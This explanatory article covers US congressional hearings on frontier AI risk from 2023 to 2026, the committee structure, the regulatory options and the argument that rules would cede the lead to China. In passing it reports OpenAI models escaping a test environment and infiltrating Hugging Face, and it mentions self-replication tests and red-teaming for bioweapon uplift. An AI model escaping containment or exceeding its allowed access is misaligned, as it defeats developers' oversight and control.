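# Congressional hearings on AI risk and the argument from competition with China

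## What a congressional hearing does and what frontier AI rules would cover

Since 2023, US congressional committees have held hearings on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Company executives, researchers and national security officials have testified that the most capable systems could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and could escape their developers' control. Many members of Congress share those worries, and many, sometimes the same ones, fear that strict domestic rules would let China take the lead. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law setting safety requirements for the most capable models, although California and New York had each enacted one.

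### How a hearing works

At a hearing, a committee takes statements from witnesses and questions them. *Hearings in the House of Representatives* (Sachs, 2004) describes hearings as the main formal way for committees to gather information early in policymaking. A hearing may concern a particular bill, the conduct of a federal agency, or suspected wrongdoing. Committees amend bills and vote on them at separate meetings called markups.

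Witnesses need an invitation. Committee staff identify candidates and often interview them first, according to *Senate Committee Hearings: Arranging Witnesses* (2026), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Committees generally look for a range of views, but a committee may choose to hear only one side, and it may add a celebrity to draw the press. In both chambers, the minority party has a right to call its own witnesses on at least one day if most of its committee members ask, but it rarely does so formally. In the House, the majority usually invites the minority's choices after negotiation and keeps control of the date and subject, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings: The "Minority Witness Rule"* (2025). If three of four witnesses at an AI hearing oppose new rules, the split may therefore reflect a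 bargain between the parties on that committee, and it is not a reliable measure of expert opinion.

Most of a witness's evidence is in the written statement. Senate witnesses must generally file theirs at least a day before the hearing, where they give only a short oral summary, often of five minutes. Committees rarely put witnesses under oath at hearings on legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings: Witness Testimony* (2026), though they do so more often in investigations. House rules also require witnesses from outside government to disclose their recent federal grants and contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings: Witness Testimony* (2015).

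Members then ask questions, which staff often draft. House rules entitle each committee member to five minutes with each witness, but the House Rules Committee notes in *House Rules Which Govern the Committee Hearing Process* that in practice the five minutes usually cover the whole panel. With four witnesses, that leaves little more than a minute for each, including the questions. Several Senate committees also limit each senator's time. Members can send further questions in writing after the hearing, and the committee may print the answers with the transcript, so a detailed reply on a technical point may appear only in those written answers.

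A committee can also compel testimony. If a person declines an invitation, the committee may issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear or hand over documents. Some committees require a majority vote or the agreement of both parties' senior members to issue one, while others leave the decision to the chair.

The great majority of Senate hearings are open to the public, but a committee can vote to close one for reasons listed in Senate rules, according to the Congressional Research Service (2010). A closed session can still be unclassified. In December 2026, House members questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, in private with a transcript. International Business Times' *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026) reported that Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee said their panel would take up classified matters separately.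 The committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, worried that secret material might come up in the unclassified sessions. For the same reason, officials who testify in public about AI and national security may be unable to share everything they know.

### Why hearings predict votes poorly

Members of Congress can voice alarm at a hearing without committing to anything, but to vote for a rule they have to settle which companies it binds, who enforces it and what the penalty is, and then answer to whoever objects. Most members of either chamber do not sit on the committee holding the hearing and may never hear the testimony. The committee's chair decides which bills reach a committee vote.

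In April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI, which is less formal than a hearing. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reported that members of both parties voiced fears. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to put sensible guardrails in place. Five months later, the House had several AI bills before it and four working days left before the election campaign. None of the bills appeared close to becoming law, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

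Sponsoring a bill is better evidence of a member's intentions than speaking at a hearing, and a recorded vote is better still. Hearings are more useful for finding out which arguments members had heard and what a company or agency was willing to put on the public record.

### Which committees have a claim on AI

No committee of Congress deals only with technology. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, complained in 2023 that several committees were exploring AI at once and that Congress lacked the structure and resources for the job. The table lists the main claims to jurisdiction over AI, taken from the Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). The institute campaigns for AI rules, but its list of jurisdictions is a matter of record. The last row is a separate case because the House created that panel to study competition with the Chinese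 Communist Party.

| Committee | Main claim on AI | Chair in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce | Interstate commerce, science policy, federal technical standards | Ted Cruz |
| House Energy and Commerce | Commerce and Energy departments, consumer protection | Brett Guthrie |
| House Science | Civilian research, federal technical standards | Brian Babin |
| Senate and House Judiciary | Justice Department; in the House, also courts and copyright | Chuck Grassley; Jim Jordan |
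| Senate and House Homeland Security | Civilian cybersecurity, protection against weapons of mass destruction | Rand Paul; Andrew Garbarino |
| Senate Banking | Export controls | Tim Scott |
| House Foreign Affairs | Export controls, treaties | Brian Mast |
| Senate and House Armed Services | Military research and use | Roger Wicker; Mike Rogers |
| Senate and House Intelligence | The intelligence agencies | Tom Cotton; Rick Crawford |
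| House select committee on China | Strategic competition with China | John Moolenaar |

Committee jurisdictions have long overlapped. Oleszek explains in *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate* that Senate rules define jurisdiction in broad policy terms, so more than one committee can claim part of a large subject. The House rule, which dates largely from 1946, also leaves gaps and overlaps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Jurisdiction and Referral*. In spring 2025, the law firm K&L Gates (2025) counted four AI hearings within a few weeks, each in a different committee, on subjects from military hacking to the power consumption of data centers.

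Divided committee jurisdiction slows legislation. The Speaker of the House can refer one bill to several committees, each of which may want changes. The two chambers also divide the work differently, so a bill on chip exports goes through Banking in the Senate and Foreign Affairs in the House, where members with different interests will rewrite it. Chairs rarely give up jurisdiction voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service's *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes* quotes one House chairman as saying, "Nobody in this institution gives up jurisdiction they believe is rightfully theirs."

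In late 2026, several Democrats proposed a new committee to bring Congress's work on AI together. It would be either a select committee, which belongs to one chamber, or a joint committee, which draws members from both. Either kind is often temporary. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked Senate leaders for a bipartisan select committee on September 9, and Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico did the same on September 24. Luján wrote that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). His committee would hold hearings and recommend policy without replacing existing committees. In November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado pressed the idea on both candidates for Democratic leader in the Senate. One of them, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, favored a joint committee.

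The resistance came from current and incoming committee chairs. Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", and Ron Wyden, who is due to chair Senate Finance, wanted to see the specifics, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming House chairs lobbied against a select panel to protect their own jurisdictions. On December 1, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Van Hollen. Schumer had not said where he stood on the proposal, and the question was still open on December 4.

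A new committee might not change much by itself. Schumer's own bipartisan working group, which Democrats formed in 2023, produced a 2024 report recommending at least $32 billion in spending over three years on AI development and safeguards. The House had a bipartisan task force in 2024, but Speaker Mike Johnson refused to reconvene it, according to MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats' AI panel's conflicts*. Such efforts have produced road maps and basic proposals, according to Hindustan Times' September 2026 article *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Members still disagree about how far any limits should go, and scattered jurisdiction makes that disagreement harder to settle, though it did not cause it.

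### What the rules would cover

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that train them. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, points out that this benchmark moves, so this year's frontier model will be ordinary later. The term usually refers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though other American companies and Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build advanced models.

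Witnesses describe two main dangers. The first is misuse, in which a person or a state uses an AI system to do serious harm. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because the model could, on its own, find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems. A criminal with such a model could use those flaws to break into a bank. The second is loss of control, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend and nobody can reliably correct or stop it. In a small-scale example in 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, connected to the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code.

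Members choose among eight main instruments, and most bills combine several. Many of the examples here come from state law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares state law with foreign and voluntary rules.

- Disclosure rules make a developer publish its plan for preventing severe harm, or report serious incidents. New York's law gives companies 72 hours to report one.
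- Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous abilities before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order of June 2026 kept such government access voluntary.
- Audits bring in an outside evaluator. The Illinois legislation requires them, while California only asks a developer to disclose whether it used one.
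- Licensing means that a company needs government permission before it trains or releases a model. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require federal approval before deployment, as AP's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reported.
- Liability rules settle who pays after harm. Under strict liability, a company pays even if nobody proves that it was careless.
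- A power to halt a model can belong to the developer or to the government. Some members want companies to keep a "kill switch" for their own systems. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models.
- Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It can set a ceiling, which bars stricter state rules, or a floor, which lets them survive. A moratorium would stop states from enforcing their AI laws for a fixed period. Congress considered one of ten years in 2025 and dropped it.
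- Export controls limit sales and transfers abroad, chiefly of advanced AI chips. They can reach models too: on June 12, 2026 the government blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for people who are not US citizens.

A witness who asks for "guardrails" could mean almost any of these rules, and some burden a company much more than others. For example, a developer can publish a safety plan without delaying a release, but a licensing rule would require an official to approve the release first.

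Bills also differ over which models and harms they cover. American bills often apply only above a high threshold of training computation, cost or revenue. The Sanders and Casar bill starts at 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. All the state bills in the CSIS comparison cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that an AI system commits with little human control. Most also cover loss of control. They define a catastrophe as causing more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. AI-generated pornography, which one member raised at the April roundtable, falls well outside these definitions.

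### The competition argument

The competition argument is that Congress should limit domestic AI rules because they would let a rival, usually China, overtake the United States. Johnson made this argument on September 13, 2026, when he told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China".

### Who controls Congress

Republicans held both chambers in 2025 and 2026, so they chaired every committee and chose the hearing topics. Their leaders called AI a priority but focused more on innovation than on safeguards. Democrats won both chambers in the election of November 3, 2026. The Rio Times' *Who Will Chair Congress's Key Committees* (2026) reported that they will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting two independents who vote with them. At the start of December, Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' House majority at 259 to 173 or better.

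The new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, with new committee chairs. The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) names Maria Cantwell as the likely chair of Senate Commerce and Sheldon Whitehouse of Senate Judiciary. Zoe Lofgren is in line to chair House Science, and Frank Pallone House Energy and Commerce. The chairs will choose the witnesses and can issue subpoenas as their committees' rules allow.

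Congress cannot make law over President Donald Trump's veto unless two-thirds of both chambers vote to override it. If every member voted, an override would need every Democrat plus 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry and in September signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the largest AI companies, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). His administration has ruled out mandatory licensing by executive order.

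His opposition to binding rules may have limits. He has spoken in favor of kill switches, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would preempt state laws. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported that shortly before the election he promised to become "Mr. Veto" but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals". Cruz, who will lose his chairmanship in January, said in November that he hoped the two parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk.

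## The Senate Judiciary hearings of 2023 and 2024: licences and early warnings

Democrats controlled the Senate in 2023 and 2024, and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut chaired the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He led its AI work with Josh Hawley of Missouri, its senior Republican. The subcommittee's September 2024 hearing was its sixth on AI in that Congress, according to a press release carried by PublicNow (2024). Three of the six, in May 2023, July 2023 and September 2024, produced most of the early testimony on frontier AI. Witnesses at all three testified under oath.

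Senators from both parties wanted to avoid repeating what had happened with social media. Section 230, a 1996 law, shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and several senators had come to see it as a mistake. Blumenthal opened the May 2023 hearing by playing a recording of a cloned version of his voice. Software had made the clone from his floor speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words.

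### Altman's proposal for a licensing agency

On May 16, 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee to consider licensing. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them, according to the committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

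Altman gave the fullest version of his plan to John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican who had asked each witness for two or three specific rules. A new agency would license any effort to build AI above a certain level of capability, and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass set safety tests before release, including one that checked whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would then audit whether the model met the standards.

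Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked what threshold the law should use. Altman thought the amount of computation used in training would be the easiest measure, although the threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or behavior, or help create new biological agents. Start-ups, researchers and open-source developers below the threshold would face lighter rules.

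Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, could not picture how licensing would work for a technology with so many uses. Altman replied that he wanted licenses for much more powerful future systems, not for the models of 2023. OpenAI could therefore support licensing without needing a license for the products it was already selling.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the industry, also wanted an agency. He proposed a review like the Food and Drug Administration's, in which a developer would have to show that a product's benefits outweighed its harms before releasing it to 100 million people. The agency would monitor products after release and could order a recall. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. He said heavy paperwork might keep out small competitors and change little else.

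Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an approach she called "precision regulation". The strictest rules would apply to the riskiest uses, companies would assess the impact of those uses, and people would have a right to know when they were dealing with a machine. Existing agencies would handle most enforcement. In her prepared remarks, she disagreed with Altman's and Marcus's proposals, as PBS's *Watch live* reported.

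The choice between regulating uses and licensing models matters a great deal for frontier AI. A rule about uses works well when a bank or an employer openly deploys a system for a known purpose, but it works poorly against a terrorist, who will not comply. A licence applies to the model before anyone has used it, so it can address dangerous abilities directly, but it slows releases.

Most senators who spoke on the question leaned toward an agency. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, the full committee's senior Republican, compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a license. When Montgomery said she did not think a new agency was necessary, he replied that he could not understand how she could say that about such a transformative technology. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had concluded that Congress could never keep up with technology and "absolutely" needed an agency.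 Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. Hirono pointed out that the same tool could write a joke or help with election fraud, which made rules about uses hard to apply. Under questioning from Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, Montgomery accepted that a specialized agency might eventually be needed.

Senators from both parties had doubts. Kennedy feared that Congress would rush to regulate something many members did not understand, and he was not sure he agreed with Marcus about safety reviews. Hawley said the companies an agency was supposed to watch usually ended up controlling it. He wanted to let people who had been harmed sue AI companies in federal court. Marcus objected that a lawsuit could take a decade, and Hawley asked whether that was slower than Congress. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, warned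 that the companies would outmatch any new agency that lacked money and scientific staff.

Altman himself raised the competition argument when Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency. His first answer was that an agency might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He took this as a reason to design the rules carefully, with the burden on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. By the time he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025, he favored much lighter federal rules.

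Senators used the same argument more bluntly against a pause. An open letter, which Marcus had signed, had called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Blumenthal said that adversaries were moving ahead and that a "flat stop sign" would worry him very much. Booker thought nobody would pause anyway. Marcus agreed that research had to keep pace with foreign rivals, but he distinguished it from deployment on a massive scale. A company could release a model to a million people, then find and fix the faults before offering it to a billion. His distinction weakens the competition argument against rules on deployment only to the extent that the country's lead depends on research rather than on how fast companies win customers.

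Several members also doubted that American rules could work alone. Durbin noted that a US agency would have no power over systems built abroad. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for global oversight, and argued that the US could use its hold over the chip supply chain to get other countries to adopt common standards. Graham said any international arrangement that left out China would fail.

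### Amodei's forecast on biological weapons

By the next hearing, on July 25, 2023, Blumenthal had decided that the country needed a regulator with the power to license high-risk development. Seven companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House the previous Friday. He welcomed the commitments but called them unspecific and unenforceable. He said the aim now was to write "real laws, enforceable laws", according to the hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

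Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used his opening statement to warn about biological weapons. His evidence concerned models from the generation of Claude 2, which Anthropic had launched that month. It is now of interest mainly as a forecast that later events can test.

Anthropic had spent six months working with outside biosecurity experts to study whether AI could supply the scarce knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. They used red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behavior out of a model. Amodei explained that some steps in making such a weapon require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and that the scarcity of this expertise protects the public. The tools of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably".

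He saw a substantial risk that, if models kept improving at the same pace, they would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years and enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. At the end of the hearing he told Hawley to aim for safeguards by 2025 or 2026, and said there was some chance the danger would come as early as 2024. He said all the government officials Anthropic had briefed found the results disquieting.

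This was serious evidence, but senators could not check much of it. Amodei gave no figures in his oral testimony for how often a model had helped or how much time it would save an attacker. The forecast also assumed that a trend would continue. He acknowledged to Blumenthal that the methods were weak and that a test could look reliable but later prove unreliable. Blumenthal had heard that another company used graduate students for similar work. Amodei would not criticize competitors, but said that in biology the key had been to use world experts and concentrate on a few questions.

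The forecast was for July 2025 to July 2026, but the first signs came earlier. In September 2024 William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told the same subcommittee that OpenAI's newest system could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help to people with basic scientific training. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, though it said it had no definitive proof that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 said that several developers had added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out such help.

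Amodei was thus roughly right about when developers would have to treat the danger as real. These decisions do not prove his stronger claim, that models would supply every missing piece. A company that cannot rule out a danger has not shown that it exists, and an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill. House committees took up the question again in 2025 and 2026.

Amodei asked Congress for three measures in 2023:

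- Secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the servers that store finished models, so that the US keeps its lead and dangerous technology stays out of the wrong hands.
- Require new models to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outside evaluators and by national security experts in government. He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran them.
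- Pay for research on how to test models, through bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. Without better measurement, he said, any regulator would be a rubber stamp.

He presented the three as a package, and the link between the first two directly answered the competition argument. Controlling the supply chain would give America "enough breathing room" to set rigorous standards for its own companies without giving up its lead. This answer depends on the controls working, because America would lose much of that breathing room if China could get enough chips or steal a finished model.

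Pre-deployment testing also does little once a dangerous model is free to download. Amodei accepted that the open-weight models of 2023 carried limited risk, but he was very worried about how they would develop. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, change the model or cut off a user, but it loses these options when it publishes the trained parameters. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who helped develop modern machine learning, wanted governments to stop companies from releasing more large models in this way.

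### China and international agreement in July 2023

The three July witnesses took different views of China. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the most about it. *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023) describes his research on how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. A month earlier he had visited the main institutions in China working on human-level AI, and he thought Americans had slightly overstated the threat.

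Russell told Blumenthal that Chinese developers were mostly building copies of American systems that were not nearly as good. At an event for the country's top 50 AI start-ups, he estimated that about 40 had state security as their main customer. He said they were very good at recognizing faces and voices, but well behind in areas such as reasoning and planning. He also said that publication targets were ruining Chinese academic research by leaving scientists no freedom to think hard about the most important problems. But China had said publicly that it meant to lead the world in AI, he said, and it was probably investing more public money than the US, though less private money. He ranked Britain as America's closest competitor in basic research.

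His assessment drew on direct contact with Chinese laboratories, which few witnesses had, but it describes mid-2023. Chinese developers have advanced since then, so it is not good evidence of the size of the gap today.

Russell also rejected the idea that safety rules hold back innovation, arguing that a system that harms people "is simply not good AI". This depends partly on how "good AI" is defined, and waiting months for approval would still delay a company. His argument about incentives was stronger. He had seen estimates that investors were putting roughly $10 billion a month into companies pursuing human-level AI, more than any public agency could match. He argued that if the law forced a company to withdraw a system that broke certain rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons, the company would have to spend its own money on understanding how its systems worked.

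Bengio wanted agreement with China as well as protection against it. He said basic safety rules should be international, perhaps set through the United Nations, and that the US needed to agree on them with China first of all. He argued that someone could build a dangerous system in a country without rules, and that computer and biological viruses cross borders. He wanted research on defenses against hostile AI to stay among allies, starting with the Group of Seven or the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, and some of it to be secret. Several countries should take part, he said, in case one of them ceased to be a democracy. He calculated that the right regulation could make a rogue AI about a hundred times less likely, but it would not stop people who ignored the rules.

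Amodei talked about chips and theft, and offered no plan for a treaty. Hawley asked whether the US should restrict or ban components made in China, and Amodei said he did not know much about that. He was concerned about where American technology ended up, including models that a foreign state might steal. Hawley then asked about an invasion of Taiwan, where a large share of advanced chips are made. Russell said that if it happened the next day, the US would be in "a huge amount of trouble". Amodei added that new chip plants in the US might take five to seven years, while the worst biological risks could be two or three years away.

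Hawley was alarmed about China but still favored strict rules at home. He concluded that the US should separate its supply chain from China's as fast as it could, and he wanted Congress to restrain American companies to protect workers, children and consumers. All three witnesses supported making companies report serious failures. Amodei said many rules involved real trade-offs with innovation, but he did not think this one did.

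### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for AI legislation, drawing on their hearings. An independent oversight body would license companies developing advanced general-purpose models, or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Companies would have to disclose information about their models and mark AI-generated content. People could hold companies liable for breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights and other harms, and Section 230 would not protect the companies from these claims. The framework also called for export controls to keep advanced chips and models from China and other adversaries. Amodei had suggested a similar combination of strict domestic rules and restrictions abroad.

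The framework never became law because it was never developed into a full bill. A year later Blumenthal was still calling it a draft and asking witnesses how to improve it. An outline can leave out the hardest choices, such as the exact threshold for a license and the limits of the new body's powers, and there had already been disagreement on both at the May 2023 hearing. Even the framework's two sponsors differed, as Blumenthal wanted a strong regulator, while Hawley had doubted that one would stay independent and preferred lawsuits. They had introduced a narrower bill in June 2023 to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, but Congress did not pass that either.

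Committee enthusiasm also achieved little without time on the Senate floor, which party leaders control. Hawley complained in July 2023 that there was endless talk about large technology companies and "absolutely zero movement" toward a vote. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was preparing his own process. Between September and December 2023, he and three colleagues held nine AI Insight Forums, where senators met privately with executives, researchers and advocates. The forums informed his working group's 2024 report, which left the detailed rules to committees.

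Republicans won the Senate in November 2024, and Blumenthal lost his chairmanship in January 2025. The Senate had never voted on the framework, so there is no roll call to show whether fear of China, distrust of agencies or lack of floor time did the most to stop it.

### Toner's reply on China in September 2024

The hearing of September 17, 2024 was meant to test company executives' promises. All four witnesses had worked for leading AI developers or helped govern one. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, had studied Chinese AI and lived in Beijing. She had served on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and he returned within days.

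Hawley read Toner part of Altman's 2023 testimony, which described OpenAI's extensive testing and outside reviews, and asked whether it was accurate. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), Toner said one could fairly describe the company's activities that way, but the important questions were how much testing was enough, who decided, and what incentives they had. She cited a case already reported in the press, in which Microsoft launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the joint safety board it had set up with OpenAI to approve releases.

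Saunders had left OpenAI that February. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) expressed worry about artificial general intelligence, which he noted OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. He thought it plausible within three years. He also said that for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have bypassed OpenAI's controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. If so, weak security inside an American company could give a rival the lead that light regulation is supposed to protect. A rule requiring better security would then serve both safety and competition.

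David Evan Harris, who had worked on safety teams at Facebook and its parent company Meta, explained why he had no faith in voluntary restraint. In 2018 Facebook chose to show fewer viral videos and lost viewers to TikTok, so Facebook and Instagram later brought in similar videos to win them back. A binding rule removes the disadvantage of restraint between companies under the same law but not between countries, which is why members kept returning to China. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, focused on what developers did not know about their own systems. She asked for federal research funding and for rules requiring companies to document their data and models.

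Hawley then said that many witnesses over the previous year and a half had told the subcommittee that Congress should do little or nothing because the US must not lose the race with China. He asked Toner why she disagreed. She agreed that the US had to watch China closely, but said people were using the competition as "an all-purpose excuse to not regulate".

Toner (2024) concluded in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* that China was "far from being poised to overtake the United States". The Chinese government was already regulating its own AI companies quite heavily, and those companies were struggling to keep up with American ones. China's economy was also in difficulty, and US export controls had limited its access to advanced chips.

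The other concerns whether rules slow innovation. Toner argued that they need not and could even help it. She cited surveys in which people were less likely to use a product if its description mentioned AI, and reasoned that sensible rules would build trust and therefore demand. If a rule did not slow American companies at all, its effect on the race with China would not matter.

The second group of reasons has held up better, because the first described Chinese AI in 2024 and has to be checked again each year. But the second group supports some rules better than others. Toner's own proposals were disclosure by developers, research on testing and safety, outside audits, whistleblower protection, more technical staff in government and clearer liability. Most of these would not require a company to wait for permission to release a model. She also praised Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, which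 included licensing, but surveys of consumer trust are weak evidence that licensing delays would do no harm.

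## The Senate Commerce hearing of May 2025 and the case for light federal rules

Toner's complaint that people were using China as an excuse not to regulate AI had little effect on the next Congress. Republicans took over the Senate in January 2025, and on May 8 Ted Cruz, the new chairman of the Commerce Committee, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Four executives testified: Altman for OpenAI, Lisa Su for the chip designer AMD, Brad Smith for Microsoft, and Michael Intrator for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power to AI developers. The panels of 2023 and 2024 had included academics and former employees of AI companies, but all four witnesses at this hearing led companies that sold AI or the equipment to run it.

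### Cruz's argument

Cruz began with China, which aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he said that the leading country would shape the global order of this century, so America "has to beat China". It could do so by trusting its entrepreneurs, he said, or it could copy what he called Europe's "command and control policies".

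Cruz used the early internet as his model for the first path. Congress deregulated telecommunications in 1996. In 1998 it put a moratorium on internet taxes to keep state laws from breaking up the new online market. Cruz said that by 2000 the country had recorded five straight years of historic highs in productivity gains and investment growth.

He cited Europe as a warning. The American and European economies were about the same size in 1993, he said, and the American one is now more than 50 percent larger. He also said European firms receive only 6 percent of the world's funding for AI start-ups, a tenth of what American firms get. He accused the Biden administration of importing Europe's approach through its executive order on AI, which he said had inspired similar efforts in state legislatures. He called even voluntary government guidance "a wolf in sheep's clothing" and proposed a light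 federal law that would also prevent "needless state overregulation".

The comparison with Europe is weaker than it sounds. Cruz himself attributed almost all of the gap to technology and shale energy, and AI rules do not affect shale production. The European Union's AI Act came into force only in August 2024, so it cannot explain a gap that has been growing since 1993. Smith offered the committee another explanation, attributing American success to 50 years of attracting the world's best people and giving them access to venture capital.

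The internet is also an awkward model for light federal rules on AI. The 1998 law blocked certain taxes but did not affect consumer protection or safety law. It first ran for three years and Congress then kept extending it, though Cruz called it a ten-year moratorium. The 1996 act contained Section 230, which gave websites a legal shield that Blumenthal, Hawley and others had come to regret. When Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, asked Altman whether the internet age had done a good job of protecting children, Altman said "not particularly".

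### Altman's change of position

Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America adopted a "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied. Two years earlier he had asked the Senate for an agency that would license powerful models and make them pass safety tests before release.

He now reasoned that an AI company needs computing power, algorithms and data, and that it will fall behind if rules restrict any of these more than they do abroad. People would then switch to a better product from another country. He told Eric Schmitt of Missouri that OpenAI often could not launch new features in the EU because of the long process there. His example shows that European users wait for some features, but it is weaker evidence that American developers would lose their technical lead, since OpenAI had built those features anyway.

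In his written statement, Altman expected artificial general intelligence within Trump's term and still warned that the same abilities that speed up science would "create new risk areas". But he told Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, that while some government policy was good, experience had left him "more afraid that it could go too far". By then OpenAI also had more to lose from a delay, because over 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

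Altman still wanted some rules. He told Schatz that self-regulation was not enough, and told John Hickenlooper of Colorado, who had asked only about voluntary testing, that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process. His position at the hearing is partly compatible with his 2023 license proposal, because the license would have covered only models above a high threshold and Cruz had asked about a heavy-handed system. But a model that must pass a government-required test before release needs prior approval in any ordinary sense. No senator at the hearing asked Altman what had become of his proposal.

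### The Democratic replies

Schatz objected that he did not think anyone on the committee, even on the Democratic side, was proposing the European-style preapproval Cruz was arguing against. That was a fair description of the committee, although Blumenthal and Hawley, who did not sit on it, had proposed licenses in 2023. Cruz's phrase also did not describe European law on frontier models well. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, but not to get a government permit before release.

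Schatz also said the country needed to "understand what we are racing for". He thought the aim was for American values to prevail abroad, so Congress had reason to care how companies built AI as well as how fast.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to win the race as much as Cruz did. She argued that technical standards speed up an industry, as shared protocols had done for the internet. She asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set standards for AI. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes, while Altman said it was not necessary but could help. Cruz later replied that "standards" was often a code word for regulations. In his written answers, Altman was more supportive of NIST, which he thought could improve the methods for testing models and help align different countries' risk rules.

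Other Democrats saw bigger threats to American leadership elsewhere. Tammy Duckworth of Illinois called the administration's plans to cut research at the national laboratories a "self-sabotaging attack", and Ben Ray Luján made a similar complaint. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota wanted rules for the riskiest uses so that scams and deliberate harm would not set the technology back. Ed Markey of Massachusetts criticized Altman's recent suggestion that government should respond quickly as problems emerge. He said biased algorithms were already affecting mortgages and job applications, so waiting would leave people unprotected.

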